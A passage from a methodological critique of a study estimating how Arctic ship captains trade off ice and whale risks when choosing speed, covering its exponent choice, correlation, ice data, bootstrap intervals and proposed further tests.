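| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Whales |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.25 | Whales, by a narrow margin |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.25 | Ice |

The captain cares about neither hazard, yet changing the exponent alone moves the weight from whales to ice. The same switch occurred when Pant and colleagues varied the exponent on the real records. At an exponent of 2, which gave them a mixture of weights, the two penalties are almost equally steep, so small differences in the local mix of ice and whales can decide which hazard gets the weight. The resemblance shows that the estimates would look much the same if Arctic captains ignored both hazards, though it does not prove that they do.

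The choice of 2 as the exponent is also less certain than it seems. It gave the smallest total gap, but the researchers measure the gap using a cost function that changes with the exponent, so comparing errors in predicted speed would be fairer. The acoustic studies they cite support exponents from 2 to 4, which includes 3 as well as 2.

The explanation for fishing ships is hard to reconcile with their speeds. If these ships rarely meet whales, their whale weight is just what remains after the other weights are set, because the weights must sum to one. An ice weight of 1 would then require the ships' total ice penalty to be no higher than the model predicts. But they average 2.07 knots against a predicted 1.43, and the ice penalty grows with the square of speed. Passenger ships raise the same problem. The discrepancy could arise because the ships were much slower in the records that count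 most, those with heavy ice or long intervals between reports, or because the estimated whale density on their routes was higher than the explanation assumes.

### What the correlation measures

In the data behind the baseline model, 52.9% of the records show a speed of exactly zero. Because the researchers set the baseline to zero after seeing that the ship had stopped, these records put no bound on the weights, and each one adds a perfect prediction to the correlation.

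The correlation is probably moderately lower among moving ships alone. Judging from the published figures, these ships average about 3.1 knots, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. If the predictions vary in proportion, an overall correlation of 0.81 corresponds to about 0.74 among moving ships.

The baseline matters more. In the speed paper, Pant and colleagues report that their model, which has no risk weights, explains about 77% of the variation in the speeds of moving ships, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. That figure is probably too high for the Arctic study, because they tested the model on randomly chosen records, and a test record could be a minute away from a training record. Leaving out a whole year is a harder test, but they do not report the baseline's accuracy under it, so nobody can tell whether adding the risk weights made the predictions better or worse.

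The two groupings also gave the same correlation of 0.81 with very different weights, which suggests that the weights contribute little to it. Predicted speeds can be wrong even when the correlation is high. For cruise ships, the correlation is 0.88, but the average predicted speed is less than half the observed average.

### What doubling a weight can show

Most of the weights are too close to 0 or 1 for the doubling test to have much power. For tankers, doubling the whale weight and rescaling moves it only from 0.996 to 0.998. For fishing ships, doing the same to the ice weight moves it from 0.9999 to 0.99995.

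The change is larger for tugs, but it affects both risks, raising their whale weight from 0.52 to 0.68 and lowering their ice weight from 0.48 to 0.32. Each ship type has only one free weight, and the two doubling tests move it in opposite directions, so if one test speeds ships up, the other will usually slow them down. Service and cargo ships sped up when the whale weight doubled and slowed when the ice weight doubled. Dredgers and unspecified ships did the reverse, by tiny amounts.

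The apparent contrast between ice and whales is therefore a single finding that, in most groups, the ice penalty slows ships more than the whale penalty does. This result depends on the formulas, the scaling constants and the environmental data, as well as on what the captains did.

The median changes of zero are not evidence of stability either, because a record of a stationary ship has a predicted speed of zero whatever the weights. Among moving ships, the half-knot grid hides many small changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

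The test is also a poor guide to policy. A charge for speeding near whales would make whale exposure more costly without making captains less concerned about ice. The doubling test reduces the ice weight at the same time, which may be why some ships speed up.

### Ice in the open-water season

The average ice concentration in the study is 0.81, meaning that ice covers 81% of the surface, which is surprisingly high for July to October. In the speed paper, which covers the same months and area, Pant and colleagues describe conditions as predominantly open water and find that ice has only a modest average effect on speed.

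The way the data represent open water may explain the high figure. The ice data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's metadata for the 2021 file of the same product list ice concentrations from 0.08 to 1, with a separate code for missing values. The researchers estimated missing values from nearby cells, so if the product leaves ice-free water blank, they may have filled it with ice by mistake. The metadata do not show whether this happened, but a map of the filled cells would.

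Even if the ice figures are correct, they vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the main ice penalty is close to a fixed multiple of speed squared wherever the ship is. A captain who sails slowly to save fuel would therefore appear to be worried about ice.

The researchers also do not say which value for ice concentration they used in the safe-speed formula. They define concentration in tenths, from 0 to 10, but report the average as 0.81. With 8.1 tenths of ice, the safe speed is 4.4 knots. If they put 0.81 into the formula without converting it, the safe speed would be 16.7 knots, and hardly any ship would exceed it.

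The curve may not suit these ships. It is meant to prevent hull damage, and the HSVA report applies it to ice-strengthened tankers, bulk carriers and gas carriers on the route north of Russia, whereas most of the Alaskan records come from tugs.

### Whales near the coast

In the whale paper, Pant and colleagues find that the density of sightings falls steeply with distance from the coast, which is also the strongest predictor of ship speed. Ships are slow within about 10 kilometres of the shore and much faster beyond 15 to 40 kilometres. Whales are therefore most common where ships also slow down for ports, shallow water and manoeuvring.

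The baseline should remove this ordinary coastal slowing. If it removes too little, the remaining slowing will look like concern for whales. But the baseline may also absorb a real response to whales, as it may for ice, and the estimated whale weight would then be too low.

Captains also had no access to the estimated whale densities. They may have reacted to sightings or local advice, or not reacted at all. The density model predicts bowhead whales better than belugas, and the researchers say that uneven survey effort may affect its estimates. A captain who slows for every whale she sees could therefore get a low whale weight if the model puts the whales in the wrong place.

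### Where the study's own figures disagree

For search-and-rescue ships, the full data give a whale weight of 0.003, which suggests a captain who responds only to ice. The bootstrap average of 0.46 suggests one who weighs the two risks about equally, but the interval runs from 0 to 1. This average may not describe any typical sample, because it would also be close to 0.46 if about half the samples gave a weight near 0 and half a weight near 1. A histogram of the 300 bootstrap estimates would show whether this happened.

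The text and the tables contradict each other about ships aground. The abstract says that ice strongly shapes their behaviour, but the full-data table gives them a whale weight of 0.97, which leaves almost no weight on ice. One passage describes their interval as extremely narrow, but the bootstrap table gives a weight of 0.66 with an interval from 0 to 1, which a later passage correctly calls wide. A risk weight for these ships has no clear meaning anyway, because a ship that is aground cannot choose its speed. Moored ships average 1.16 knots in the study, which suggests that many of the status codes are wrong or out of date.

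The whale weight for fishing also depends on how the researchers group the records. Fishing ships have a weight of 0.0001, with an interval whose width rounds to zero at two decimal places. Ships whose status is "engaged in fishing" have a weight of 0.41 in the full data and 0.72 in the bootstrap. The two groups overlap only partly, since a fishing ship may be travelling to or from its fishing grounds, but the difference makes it hard to treat the 0.0001 as a stable preference.

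The tugs' weight of 0.52 needs a different check because it is close to one half, which is both the neutral starting point and the value towards which the penalty pulls. With so many tug records a small penalty should hardly matter, but the study does not report the penalty's strength. The bootstrap samples are about a fourteenth the size of the full data, so a fixed penalty counts about 14 times as much in them. For ten of the 14 ship types, including tugs, the bootstrap average is closer to one half than the full-data estimate is. The penalty could explain this, as could the fact that estimates near 0 or 1 have little room to move except inwards.

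The bootstrap intervals may be too wide or too narrow. The published method omits the rescaling for smaller samples. With it, the interval for tugs would shrink from 0.28–0.72 to about 0.46–0.57, and the interval for cargo ships from 0.00–0.43 to about 0.17–0.29, so the two types would differ clearly. But resampling whole ships instead of short tracks could make the intervals much wider again.

### Which conclusions survive

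The wide intervals support the researchers' view that the records do not determine weights for cruise ships, pilot vessels, search-and-rescue ships and service ships. The speeds of tugs and cargo ships may also depart from the baseline in different ways, but this does not show that their captains value whales differently.

The claims about fishing ships and tankers are much weaker, because the formula and the normalisation can produce weights near 0 or 1 even when the ships have no such priorities. The study also does not establish that ice matters more to captains than whales do, or that a charge for speeding near whales would fail. Those claims could still be true, and the same records would allow better tests of them.

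| Further analysis | Claim it would test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the two weights separately, allowing both to be zero | Fishing ships respond to ice, and tankers to whales | The weight in question stays clearly above zero |
| Simulate ships that ignore both hazards, then apply the study's method | Weights near 0 or 1 reveal priorities | The method does not return such weights for these ships |
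| Compare the full model with the baseline alone, using only moving ships in years left out of the fit | The risk weights help to explain speeds | The full model predicts speeds better |
| Remove the penalty and start the search from several different weights | Tugs balance the two risks | The weight stays near 0.52 |
| Check the units and the filled cells in the ice data, then refit | Ice is the dominant influence | The ice weights stay similar after any corrections |
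| Leave ice and distance to the coast out of the baseline | The baseline does not hide responses to ice or whales | The weights stay similar |
| Resample whole ships and correct for sample size | Tugs and cargo ships have different weights | Their intervals do not overlap |
| Raise the whale weight and keep the ice weight fixed | A charge for speeding near whales would have little effect | Predicted speeds near whales hardly fall |

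The first analysis would need little extra computing. For each ship type, the researchers could calculate the total gap over a grid of values for the two weights and see which pairs fit almost equally well.
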